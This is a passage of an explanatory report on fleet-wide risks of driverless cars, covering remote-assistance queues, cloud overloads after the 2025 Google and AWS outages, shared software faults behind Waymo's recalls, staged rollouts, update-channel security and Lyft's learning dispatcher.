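R = N × S ÷ c − Z

where N is the number of cars, S the time an answer takes, c the number of agents and Z the driving time between questions. If this gives less than S, there is no queue, and R is simply S. The formula uses averages. Chance bunching adds some waiting when the agents are nearly all busy.

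| Driving time between questions | Length of each stop | Cars driving | Cars standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 506 s | 210 | 590 |
| 6 minutes | 326 s | 420 | 380 |
| 10 minutes | 86 s | 700 | 100 |
| 15 minutes | 60 s | 750 | 50 |
| 30 minutes | 60 s | 774 | 26 |

The queue disappears when cars drive for about ten and a half minutes between questions. Below that, the number of cars standing in the road rises quickly. If a blackout cuts the driving time from 15 minutes to 3, that number rises almost twelvefold.

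Doubling the agents to 140 would also get 420 cars moving, and each stop would last 163 seconds. With 1,600 cars and the original 70 agents, 210 cars would still be driving, but the number standing would rise by 800 and each stop would last nearly 20 minutes.

Removing cars, on the other hand, doesn't reduce the number driving until the queue has gone. With 280 cars, the agents can just keep up and 210 cars are driving, the same number as with 800. An operator could therefore park the other 520 off the road without losing any service. This is the best argument for Koopman's view, but the operator has to park the cars before the queue forms, while they can still get through the junctions.

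The example's invented inputs are much harsher than conditions in the real blackout. In the example, agents answer 4,200 questions an hour, each after the car has been stopped for more than eight minutes. During the blackout, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in 11 hours, so they must have asked less often, received answers sooner, or both.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

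Doing the same calculation for a real fleet would require knowing how often its cars ask for help and how long the answers take. All seven companies withheld the first figure from Senator Markey. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, called it a trade secret in a letter published with that of Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

If each answer took an agent one minute, Waymo's ratio of one agent to about 43 cars would allow each car one answer every 43 minutes. McNamara wrote that agents normally reply within seconds, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies. He also expects requests per mile to keep falling, so staff would not need to grow as fast as the fleet.

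Figures from ordinary days may well be accurate, but they are a poor guide to a blackout, when the cars' requests share one cause and don't resolve themselves. A lorry blocking a lane may drive off while a car's request is pending, whereas a traffic signal without power stays dark. The highest rate of requests in a past emergency, and how long the cars waited, would be more useful.

Motional, another of the seven, told Markey that unusual fixed obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting round obstacles. But Motional didn't disclose the total number of interactions, so the percentages don't show how often its cars still need help.

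The companies were more forthcoming about latency, the time a message takes to travel between car and helper. The table gives the one-way figures they supplied in letters or later correspondence, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms (US centres), 250 ms (Philippines) | Not published |
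| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Markey's office sees a serious risk in this spread and notes that no federal standard sets an acceptable latency for remote assistance. The concern seems misplaced for a car stopped at a dark signal. In the worked example, a car waits 446 seconds for an agent, about 3,000 times Waymo's US latency, and replacing the overseas agents with agents in the US would save a tenth of a second each way.

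The concern is more justified for Tesla, whose operators may, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. According to research cited by Markey's office, remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds. A car at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres in that time.

### A wrong answer near a school bus

A remote agent can answer in time and still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it stood there, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary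 account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). As of that account, from March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the cause.

Other Waymo cars had passed school buses without such advice, and those incidents led to the December 2025 recall. NHTSA took up the issue again in November 2026 with a query covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

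All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office is right that the Austin case casts doubt on this, but the assurance may hold for some kinds of advice. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect. McNamara gave the example of a Waymo car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. This protection is weakest for the questions that a car most needs a human to answer. In Austin, the car requested a fact that it couldn't establish for itself, so it had little to check the reply against.

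Markey's office also asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. The agent probably had a licence, since the Waymo agents without US licences work in the Philippines. A frozen picture might explain the mistake, but a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter, because the bus was standing still with its lights flashing.

There is no sign that the agent in Novi was overloaded. Long queues could still cause errors like this, because Waymo rates its agents on handling time as well as correctness, and people make more mistakes when they hurry. It would be safer for the car to wait near a possible school bus until a second agent agreed with the first. Agents would then have to answer each such question twice, which is manageable when these questions are rare.

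### Servers that stay overloaded

The cloud layer's computers can also fall behind, and they can take longer to recover than a team of agents. In the worked example, if the power came back and the cars returned to one question every 15 minutes, the queue of 520 cars would clear in about 14 minutes. A server, however, may stay overloaded long after the original problem has gone, because programs that get no reply within a set time tend to send their requests again.

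Suppose a routing server can handle 1,000 requests a second, oldest first, and normally receives 700. The software in each car waits two seconds for a reply and sends each request up to three times. If the server stops for three seconds, about 2,800 requests are waiting when it restarts, so a new one takes nearly three seconds to reach the front. By then the car's software has timed out and sent the request again, so the server spends its full capacity on requests that have already timed out. Each car now sends every request three times, which raises the load to 2,100 requests a second, and the server never catches up.

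To end the overload, engineers have to cut the original traffic to below 333 requests a second (a third of the server's capacity) or stop the cars from retrying. A minute earlier, the server was easily handling more than twice that traffic.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this kind of breakdown in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). In a metastable failure, a trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a sustaining effect keeps it there after the trigger has gone. Here the trigger is the three-second stop, and the sustaining effect is the retries. Bronson and colleagues call a system vulnerable if it is working normally but carries enough load for a trigger to trap it in the bad state. The routing server is vulnerable at any load between 333 and 1,000 requests a second. Operators often run servers in their vulnerable range on purpose, since spare capacity costs money.

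Such failures are fairly common. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations in public incident reports. They attributed at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade to such failures. Retries sustained the failure in more than half of the incidents they studied. Companies choose which outages to write up, so these counts don't give the true rate.

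Stopped cars could themselves prolong an overload. If a car waiting for an answer blocks another, and the second car asks for help because it can't move, new requests can keep joining the queue even after the lights come back on. Waymo's count of 1,593 stops includes some caused by congestion, but the company has not said how many of those led to further requests.

### Two cloud outages in 2025

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began when a faulty policy change crashed Service Control in every region. This program checks whether customers' requests are authorised and within their quotas. According to Google's incident report, engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within about 40. Most regions then recovered.

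In a large region called us-central1, however, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read their policies from. Google had not built randomised delays into the restarts. Its engineers had to limit how fast new copies started and redirect some of the traffic to other databases. Full recovery in that region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes, several times longer than the repair.

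The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 came closer to a textbook metastable failure. According to *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (Amazon Web Services, 2025), an automation fault left DynamoDB, a database that many other services rely on, without a valid internet address in the Northern Virginia region. Engineers had fixed the address by 2.25 a.m. Pacific time, more than two and a half hours later.

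The failure then spread to a program that tracks the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. The program holds a lease on each server, a record of recent contact that it must renew at intervals. Many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unreachable, and the program had so many to renew that its attempts timed out. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Amazon called this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4.14 a.m., after trying several other remedies, they began to restrict incoming work and restart selected machines, which emptied the queues. The program restored the last lease at 5.28 a.m., three hours after the original fault had ended, but customers could not start new virtual machines normally until the early afternoon.

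Neither provider mentioned driverless cars, so any lesson for a fleet is an inference. Still, a lease on a server works much like the heartbeat between a car and the cloud layer. After an outage, an operator's servers might have to re-establish contact with every car before the attempts time out. They could do this easily for 4,000 cars but fail for a million, and a test with the smaller fleet would not reveal the problem. The cause of the Wuhan outage is not public, so it is unknown whether anything similar prolonged it.

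When AWS couldn't start new virtual machines in Northern Virginia, those already running mostly kept working. A car that needs the cloud only to start a trip could likewise finish one already under way during a similar failure.

### Keeping an overload small

Randomised retry delays would have prevented part of Google's trouble, and they are easy to add. Suppose 4,000 cars lose contact with a server that can reconnect 100 of them a second. If they all try again after five seconds, 4,000 requests arrive together and most time out. If each car instead picks a random moment in the next minute, about 67 requests arrive each second, which the server can handle. After a second failure, each car doubles the period from which it picks. Doubling would achieve little without the randomness, because the cars would still retry together after 5, 10 and 20 seconds. A car that drives itself can usually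 wait another minute for its map update, but a passenger's emergency call needs a separate path because it can't be delayed.

A server can also refuse work, which engineers call load shedding. The routing server in the earlier example would not have got stuck if it had discarded every request older than two seconds and refused new ones whenever its queue was too long to answer them in time. Refusing a request has to take much less work than answering it, and the cars must not retry immediately after a refusal.

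Human helpers can also postpone less urgent work. Waymo's agents suggest ways round obstacles and check whether a car's interior is clean, and the cleanliness checks could wait during an emergency. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its helpers are and will make fewer robotaxis available if they have too much to do, its general counsel told Markey in a letter published with Interiano's. As a routine measure, this can take cars out of service before a queue forms. Zoox can also bring in more helpers or transfer sessions to another centre.

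Another defence is to divide the cloud layer into cells. Each cell has its own servers and database and serves the cars of one region, so an overload in San Francisco would not affect Phoenix. The separation has to be complete, though. Google runs Service Control separately in each region, but all the regions received the same faulty policy data within seconds.

A cell's failure can also cause other cells to fail if they take on its cars. If four cells each run at 80% of capacity and one fails, moving its cars to the other three raises their load to 107% of capacity, and they fail too. An operator can avoid this by keeping more capacity in reserve or by leaving a failed cell's cars to operate without a cell.

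The same division works badly for human agents. If Waymo split its 70 agents evenly among ten cities, San Francisco would have seven, and in the worked example seven agents would keep only 21 cars moving. Sharing the agents is better, and Waymo appears to do this, since McNamara described them as returning to a general pool after each answer. But a blackout in one city can then keep cars waiting in all the others. Reserving a few agents for each city and sharing the rest would limit that, though it would make queues somewhat longer where the emergency is.

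Some questions will go unanswered however an operator arranges its servers and staff, so its engineers have to decide in advance how long a car should wait for an answer and what it should do if none comes. Interiano told Markey that Aurora requires its driverless trucks to carry out a safe manoeuvre by themselves if nobody responds, such as pulling off the freeway. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, a car could wait a minute and then cross as at any four-way stop, without the check it had stopped for, or it could pull over beyond the junction if it had room.

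## Faults shared by every vehicle through common software and updates

Aurora's trucks run the same software, so they all carry the same instruction for when nobody answers. An error in such an instruction is present in every vehicle. Human drivers make mistakes too, but a taxi driver who misreads a closure sign in Phoenix doesn't cause several thousand other drivers to make the same mistake.

### The beta-factor model

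Nuclear engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. A reactor might have three pumps for one job, and the chance of losing all three looked tiny as long as the calculation treated their failures as independent. But the pumps could share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a design flaw. Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed a correction that needs only one extra number. Beta (β) is the share of each unit's failure rate that comes from causes that disable all the units together. If each unit fails at a rate λ, then

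rate of independent failures for each unit = (1 − β) × λ

rate of failures of all units together = β × λ

Suppose 100,000 vehicles run around the clock and each fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The fleet then averages 10 failures an hour. If the failures are independent, the hourly number stays fairly close to 10, and even the worst hour in a century would probably have fewer than 30.

If 1% of the failure rate comes from a shared cause, the whole fleet fails together once in a million hours on average, or about once in 114 years. At 10%, it happens about once in 11 years. The average is still 10 failures an hour in both cases, but the worst hour now has 100,000 failures. In the 1% case, independent failures drop from 10 to 9.9 an hour, and shared failures add the other 0.1, which is 100,000 failures spread over a million hours.

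The rate of fleet-wide failures, β × λ, doesn't depend on the number of vehicles. A fleet of 100,000 would fail together just as often as a fleet of 100, but each failure would affect more vehicles. An operator that has run a few hundred cars for five years without a fleet-wide failure has therefore learned rather little about what to expect with a million.

Engineers commonly use values of β between about 1% and 10% for duplicated hardware. Choosing a value for software is harder. A bug is present in every copy, so in one sense β is close to 100%, but the copies fail together only if they all meet the conditions that trigger it at the same time.

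A later variant, the binomial failure rate model, allows for this by letting each shared event affect only some of the units. Suppose each event affects 1% of the vehicles, perhaps those on a freeway in heavy rain. If shared causes still account for 1% of each vehicle's failure rate, such events must happen 100 times as often, or about once in 14 months, and each stops about 1,000 vehicles. The average remains 10 failures an hour. An operator would notice this pattern much more easily than one catastrophe a century, and it is closer to what road fleets have experienced so far.

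### What sets a shared fault off

Some triggers, such as a crashed server, an expired security certificate or a bad command from the cloud layer, reach every car at once. The Wuhan outage probably had a trigger of this kind, whichever account of its cause is right. Other triggers are part of the road, and a car fails only when it reaches them.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes, and Waymo later said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement. The second car had the same software and encountered the same unusual situation, so it made the same mistake. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists the recall that followed among several from the past few years, including one that concerned poles and similar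 fixed objects.

Because cars in a fleet share software, regulators can infer from one car's error that others have probably made it too, whereas police could infer almost nothing about other drivers from one person's offence. After a single Waymo car drove round a stopped school bus in 2025, NHTSA noted that the company's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo later linked 12 citations to one software fault, which supported NHTSA's inference.

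The recall filings also show how long each fault had been in the software. The table covers four Waymo recalls and is based on the company's filings with NHTSA, including *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

| Fault | Software affected | Events in the filing | Recall decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | March 2022 to November 2024 | 16 collisions | 1 May 2025 |
| Leaving stopped school buses too early | 20 August to 5 November 2025 | 12 citations | 2 December 2025 |
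| Driving into floods on faster roads | March 2022 to April 2026 | 1 | 24 April 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | March 2022 to May 2026 | 13 entries | 8 June 2026 |

Only the school bus fault began with a particular software release. The others were present from the start of the period the filings cover, and became apparent when the cars drove more miles or began to use new kinds of road.

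### How an update made cars leave school buses

Waymo's software had for some time included features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features caused no known trouble around school buses until the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted the behavior of other road users. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way while the stop arm was still out. Waymo described this sequence to NHTSA. The existing features and the new predictions may each have looked sound when tested separately, because the danger came from their combination.

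In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and passed the bus before it had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, but its engineers identified the fault only in October, while investigating a rise in such events. The delay is understandable, because one car passing one bus could have many explanations, and it usually takes several cases to show a shared cause.

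The fix reached the last cars on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that by the end of that month, the Austin school district had told the regulator about five more incidents, which the district said happened after Waymo claimed to have updated the software. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, since it took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. That delay can't explain later cases, such as one in January, when a Waymo car passed a bus in Austin after a remote agent gave a wrong answer. The NTSB is investigating that case along with similar incidents in the district.

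NHTSA's query of November 2026 rests on the finding, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. That majority is consistent with some improvement after the fix or with none. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months before the fix was complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, which would leave about four months after the fix when its cars were still being cited. If nothing had improved during those months, about two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix, and more if the fleet was growing. To tell whether the fix helped, investigators need the number of school buses the cars met in each period.

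The incidents show that the hotfix didn't solve the whole problem. A car can pass a school bus because its software calculates that the car is in the way, because it fails to recognise the bus's lights, or because a person tells it to go. The hotfix was aimed mainly at the first of these causes, although Waymo said it included other improvements for driving around school buses.

### Three rounds of closed freeway lanes

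In Phoenix, one Waymo car drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had given the fleet better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered a freeway construction zone by driving between the cones that marked off a lane. Waymo told NHTSA that its driving system had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

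That second explanation resembles the school bus fault. In each case, the software prioritized the wrong one of two reasonable goals. Keeping clear of a freeway hazard and getting out of the way of a bus are both usually right, so engineers can't simply delete either rule.

In May, a Waymo robotaxi carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove through a construction zone. Slade said in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that the car sped up with police behind it and eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. He thought they were going to die. Waymo gave him three free rides, worth up to $40 each.

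Waymo's June update was meant to help its cars recognise construction zones, rank them above other hazards and slow down when they might be in one, but cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. The recall papers list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Nobody was hurt. The last three incidents came after Waymo narrowed its operating limits on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures, Infobae (2026) reported.

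Waymo hasn't explained publicly why the narrower limits failed. They may have depended on knowing where the closures were. Road crews start early, finish late and move their cones, and a rule that keeps cars away from listed closures doesn't cover unlisted ones. A ban on all freeway driving would have kept those three cars out without a list of closures, but it prevents far more trips.

California imposed that cruder measure on 11 November, when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The DMV said the cars posed an "imminent hazard" there and that the latest incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo must show that its cars can deal with construction zones and emergency vehicles before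 they may return to freeways. The order covers driverless testing as well as passenger trips, so the freeway tests that Waymo says it will continue have a specialist behind the wheel.

The DMV said three cars entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, so these were probably not the three cars of 9 November. The other incident it cited was on 6 November, when a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

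If the Burlingame cars are among the eight in the recall papers, 18 of the 24 entries counted in the two freeway recalls fell on four days: five in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area, three near Burlingame and three on 9 November. This is roughly what the binomial version of the model predicts. A set of cones that confuses one car also confuses the next car running the same software. Some of those layouts may have confused human drivers too, but people tend to vary in what they find confusing.

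Clusters like these also give an operator a chance to stop the later cars. If the first car's recordings show that it has driven into a closure, the cloud layer can close that stretch of road to all the others within minutes. Waymo's published chronology gives dates but no times, so it doesn't show whether the later cars on those days followed the first by two minutes or six hours.

Because Waymo's vehicles share software, the freeway restriction affected the whole fleet. The company also stopped freeway trips outside California, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and the recall covered all 4,488 vehicles without a final remedy. Waymo's more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles kept operating on surface streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). For passengers today, a slower trip is an inconvenience. In a city that relied on driverless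 cars for most journeys, taking them off the freeways overnight might be the right decision and still cause serious disruption.

### Updates that broke cars: Tesla in 2021, Jeep in 2025

Makers of ordinary cars have also sent out updates that introduced faults. Having a driver makes these failures less dangerous in some ways. Two cases are useful because the faults appeared so quickly.

Tesla released version 10.3 of its "Full Self-Driving" beta, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, on the weekend of 23 October 2021. Within a day, drivers reported false collision warnings, and in some cars the automatic emergency brakes came on without cause. Tesla traced the problem to a break in communication between two chips in the car's computer, which led the software to miscalculate the speed of other vehicles. The company returned cars to the previous version and began to distribute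 a corrected one on 25 October. Tesla recalled 11,704 vehicles, and nearly all had the correction within a week.

In October 2025, Jeep sent some of its 4xe plug-in hybrids an update for the telematics system, which handles the car's communications. But owners reported that their cars lost drive power, in some cases at highway speed. Jeep withdrew the update and issued a fix, but people who had already installed the update were stranded or had to drive carefully in the meantime.

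The two updates differ in how far the damage could spread. Tesla's beta went to well under 1% of the cars it had sold, which was in effect a staged rollout, although the testers were customers on public roads. Jeep's case is a warning that communications updates deserve the same caution. An operator that tests driving software for weeks but sends out a communications update overnight is assuming that the update can't affect the driving software, but in a modern car the two often share a network.

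The Jeep fault also appeared during driving, some time after installation, so a self-check confirming that everything had started normally after the update would not have detected it.

### What one correction can do

A large advantage of shared software is that each fault has to be fixed only once. For example, the flood limits of April 2026 reached every Waymo car on the day of the incident. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners and waits for them to visit a garage, and many never do. Waymo owns its cars, so it did not have to contact owners or wait for them to act.

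Correcting a fault across the whole fleet can considerably reduce the number of incidents. In a fleet that drives two million miles a week, a fault that appears once per million miles causes about two incidents a week, or roughly 100 a year. If the operator finds the fault after the first month and takes 12 days to correct every car, it causes about 12 incidents in total. A human driver can also learn from a near miss, but other drivers do not learn from it.

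Distributing a software fix is often quicker than developing it. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a collision, according to AutoSpies, an enthusiast site. A Reuters report in The Straits Times gives the same outline. The update finished reaching the fleet on 6 November, six months after the crash, and distribution took less than two of those months. Every car in the fleet had the fault while engineers worked on it.

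The fix for gates and chains took 49 days to reach 1,212 vehicles in late 2024, four times as long as the school bus hotfix took to reach a fleet two and a half times the size. It was slow because the company had been improving the software in steps and included this release in its normal schedule. One of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout.

A quick correction can be incomplete. Waymo described the flood limits to NHTSA as an interim remedy for faster roads, and in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets.

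### How much a staged rollout can catch

A staged rollout works well if the new fault appears often. Suppose a release makes one car in 20 lose power on its first day. In a trial with 45 cars, about 1% of Waymo's fleet, there is a 90% chance that at least one will fail that day. The operator can then stop the rollout with more than 4,400 cars unaffected.

Rare faults are much harder to catch. If a fault shows on average once in M miles, the chance of seeing it at least once in m miles of driving is

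P = 1 − e^(−m/M)

To have a 95% chance of revealing a fault, a trial has to cover about three times the average distance between the fault's occurrences. For a fault that occurs once per million miles, that is about three million miles. If each of the 45 cars drives 150 miles a day, together they cover 6,750 miles a day, and the trial takes about 444 days.

| Share of the fleet in the trial | Vehicles | Miles a day | Days for a 95% chance of seeing the fault |
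|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 6,750 | 444 |
| 10% | 449 | 67,350 | 44 |
| 50% | 2,244 | 336,600 | 9 |
| 100% | 4,488 | 673,200 | 4.5 |

Even 150 miles a day may be too high an estimate. Two million miles a week, divided among the 3,067 vehicles in the school bus recall, is about 93 miles per vehicle per day. At that rate, the 45 cars would need almost two years, which is longer than any operator waits. A one-week trial at 150 miles a day has an under 5% chance of revealing the fault.

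One occurrence per million miles is a realistic rate for such a fault. Waymo received its 12 school bus citations within about seven weeks, in which the fleet drove some 14 million miles, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Other cases presumably went uncited. The release had been on the road since 20 August and went into broad use in mid-September, so the limited stage lasted less than a month. Waymo hasn't said how many cars took part, but a trial of that length could well have missed the fault.

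Exposing a fault of this kind takes the same total mileage however many cars have the new release, and on average the fault causes one incident before anyone can detect it. Staging the release reduces the number of incidents between the first one and the correction. In the school bus case, this period lasted eight weeks, from 22 September to 17 November, and the fleet drove about 16 million miles. If only 1% of the cars had been running the new release, they would have driven about 160,000 miles in that time, probably with no further incidents. But the operator would have had to stop the rollout at the first incident, and Waymo's engineers needed a series of them to notice a pattern.

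Staging a release helps far more when a fault has a common trigger, such as a date or a server message. It can reduce the number of cars lost at once from 4,488 to 45, but only if the trigger arrives during the trial. If a release fails when the clocks change in November, a trial in September will not reveal the fault.

Operators can improve these odds by choosing the trial cars carefully. A release tested only in Phoenix in July will have encountered hardly any school buses and no snow. Operators can also keep a similar group of cars on the old version in the same streets and compare how often each group brakes hard or requests help, since these events are far more common than collisions. They can also run the new software on recordings of old trips, which could test it on a thousand stopped school buses in an afternoon. Such a test would very likely have exposed the August fault if someone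 had selected recordings with school buses and the replay had continued long enough after each stop for the car to start moving again.

### Going back to the previous version

The obvious response to a bad release is a rollback, which returns the cars to their previous software version. Many vehicle computers make this fairly easy by keeping two copies of their software. The car runs one copy while it writes the update to the other, then switches to the updated copy at the next start. If that copy fails to start, the car switches back.

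Rollback worked for Tesla because version 10.2 was available, recent and acceptable. In the school bus case, Waymo could perhaps have rolled back to a release from before 20 August, but it would have lost any other improvements in the newer software. It wrote a hotfix instead. For floods and construction zones, Waymo had no suitable earlier release to restore, since the affected software dated back to March 2022. The nearest equivalent to a rollback was to restrict where the cars could drive, by keeping them off freeways or off roads that might flood.

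A rollback also works only if the car can still receive instructions. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to computers running Windows, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. The company withdrew the file in less than an hour and a half. By then, many machines were repeatedly crashing on startup and couldn't stay connected long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. With a fleet of driverless cars, technicians would first have to get through the traffic jams caused by the stopped cars.

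CrowdStrike had treated the file as data, so it didn't go through the staged release that the company used for its programs. Fleet operators are tempted to skip staged release for maps and operating limits too, because these are useful partly when they reach all the cars within hours. It would make no sense, for example, to test a flood warning for a week. But a corrupted map can stop a fleet as thoroughly as bad code. One compromise is to send such changes to a few parked cars first, wait ten minutes to see whether the cars still work, and then send the changes to the rest. This would catch a file that crashes every computer that reads it, but not one that sends cars down the wrong road.

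### If somebody else sends the commands

An operator can correct every car in a day through the update channel, and an intruder who gained control of it could tamper with every car just as quickly. The beta-factor model is of little help with this risk because it treats shared failures as random events with a steady rate, whereas an attacker can choose when to strike and would presumably pick the worst moment, such as rush hour in a storm.

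In 2017, a Tesla owner and security researcher named Jason Hughes found flaws in the company's servers that let him send commands to any car in its fleet. He reported them and demonstrated the problem to Tesla's head of software security by making a car in California move while he was in North Carolina. Tesla closed the flaws within hours and paid him $50,000. The news site Electrek made the story public in 2020. Hughes could only use functions that Tesla's servers already offered, such as moving a parked car slowly, so he couldn't have driven the cars at speed. The cloud layer of a robotaxi fleet offers more control, including choosing destinations, changing where cars may drive and replacing their software.

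Even without an intruder, remote access requires a fleet operator to trust the supplier. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses in a disused mine, away from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was an older bus from VDL of the Netherlands. Ruter found that Yutong had remote access to its bus for updates and diagnosis, including access to the control of the battery and power supply, and concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates over the air. Ruter reported no evidence that Yutong had ever misused its access, and most makers of connected vehicles have similar access. The same possibility exists with any company that keeps the ability to update what it has sold.

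Operators usually protect software with a digital signature, which the vehicle checks before it installs anything. If the operator keeps the signing key offline, an intruder who takes over the update servers still can't make vehicles accept altered code. Everyday commands are harder to protect this way because the cloud layer has to issue them within seconds, too quickly for someone to retrieve an offline key each time.

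An operator can limit the damage a false command could do. A false order to avoid a certain road is mostly harmless, but a false order to stop at once could be dangerous, so the onboard driving system could treat any order to stop as an instruction to find a safe place first. The servers could also send an unusual order to only a hundred cars until a second person approves sending it to the rest, though this would delay a genuine order to stay out of flood water.

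Ruter said it would look at ways to delay incoming updates so that its staff could examine them before they reached a bus. The delay would give some protection against malicious or careless updates, but useful updates would also reach the buses later.

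## Algorithms that go on learning while they dispatch and route vehicles

Ruter could hold back an update for inspection because updates arrive as files at known times. A dispatcher that learns online changes a little with every match it makes, so there is no such file to hold back.

The best-documented dispatcher of this kind belongs to the American ride-hailing company Lyft. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) describe its design and testing in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*. Lyft's dispatcher is a good precedent for the algorithm but a weaker one for a driverless fleet, because it matched riders with human drivers.

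### How the dispatcher learns

The simplest rule is to send each rider the nearest free car. When few cars are free, the nearest one may be far away, and the long drive to the pickup leaves even fewer cars for the next rider. Lyft therefore collects requests for a few seconds and matches them together. Suppose car A is three minutes from a rider and car B is two minutes away. A second rider then appears five minutes from B and ten from A. Nearest-first matching sends B to the first rider and A to the second, which takes 12 minutes of driving in total. The opposite assignment takes 8.

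Batching still ignores where the trips end, which is where the cars will look for their next passengers. Lyft's dispatcher therefore keeps an estimate, V(s), of what a driver in state s will earn over the next few hours. The state is a place and a time, together with the supply and demand nearby. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value of that state is $225. With each match, the dispatcher corrects its estimate:

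V(s) becomes V(s) + a × [r + g × V(s′) − V(s)]

- r is the reward, which is the fare, or zero if the car stays idle.
- s′ is the state in which the trip ends.
- g is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later earnings count for less. It is smaller for longer trips.
- a is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that one correction removes.

Suppose a car is downtown, where V(s) is $40, and two people want trips of the same length. One would pay $18 to go to a suburb where V is $20, and the other would pay $14 to go to a station where V is $45. With g = 0.95, the bracket is 18 + 19 − 40 = −3 for the suburb and 14 + 42.75 − 40 = 16.75 for the station. The dispatcher chooses the station trip, although its fare is lower. With a = 0.1, it raises its estimate for downtown by a tenth of 16.75, to about $41.68.

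The term in brackets determines the correction and also serves as the weight of a possible match when the dispatcher looks for the set of matches with the highest total weight. By this rule alone, the suburban passenger gets no car, because the match's negative weight means that waiting downtown is worth more. Lyft's weights also allow for the chance that someone cancels.

An idle car lowers the estimate slightly every four seconds, because Lyft treats each four-second wait as a trip with no fare. If g is 0.95 for a quarter of an hour, 20 cars that wait downtown for an hour without a passenger reduce the estimate from $40 to about $26.50.

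The pickup-time estimate described earlier moved towards a measured time. Here the target contains another estimate, V(s′), so if the dispatcher overrates the station, it will soon overrate every place from which cars go there. Lyft also shares each correction among overlapping zones and time periods, so that a rarely visited street still has a usable value. It considered neural networks for this but rejected them as not transparent enough for such a critical component.

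### A month of switching it on and off

In 2021 Lyft tested the dispatcher with a switchback experiment, in which a whole region alternates between the old algorithm and the new one. It could not test the dispatcher by using it for half of its riders, because both halves would have drawn on the same drivers, and better positioning for one group would have changed the results for the other.

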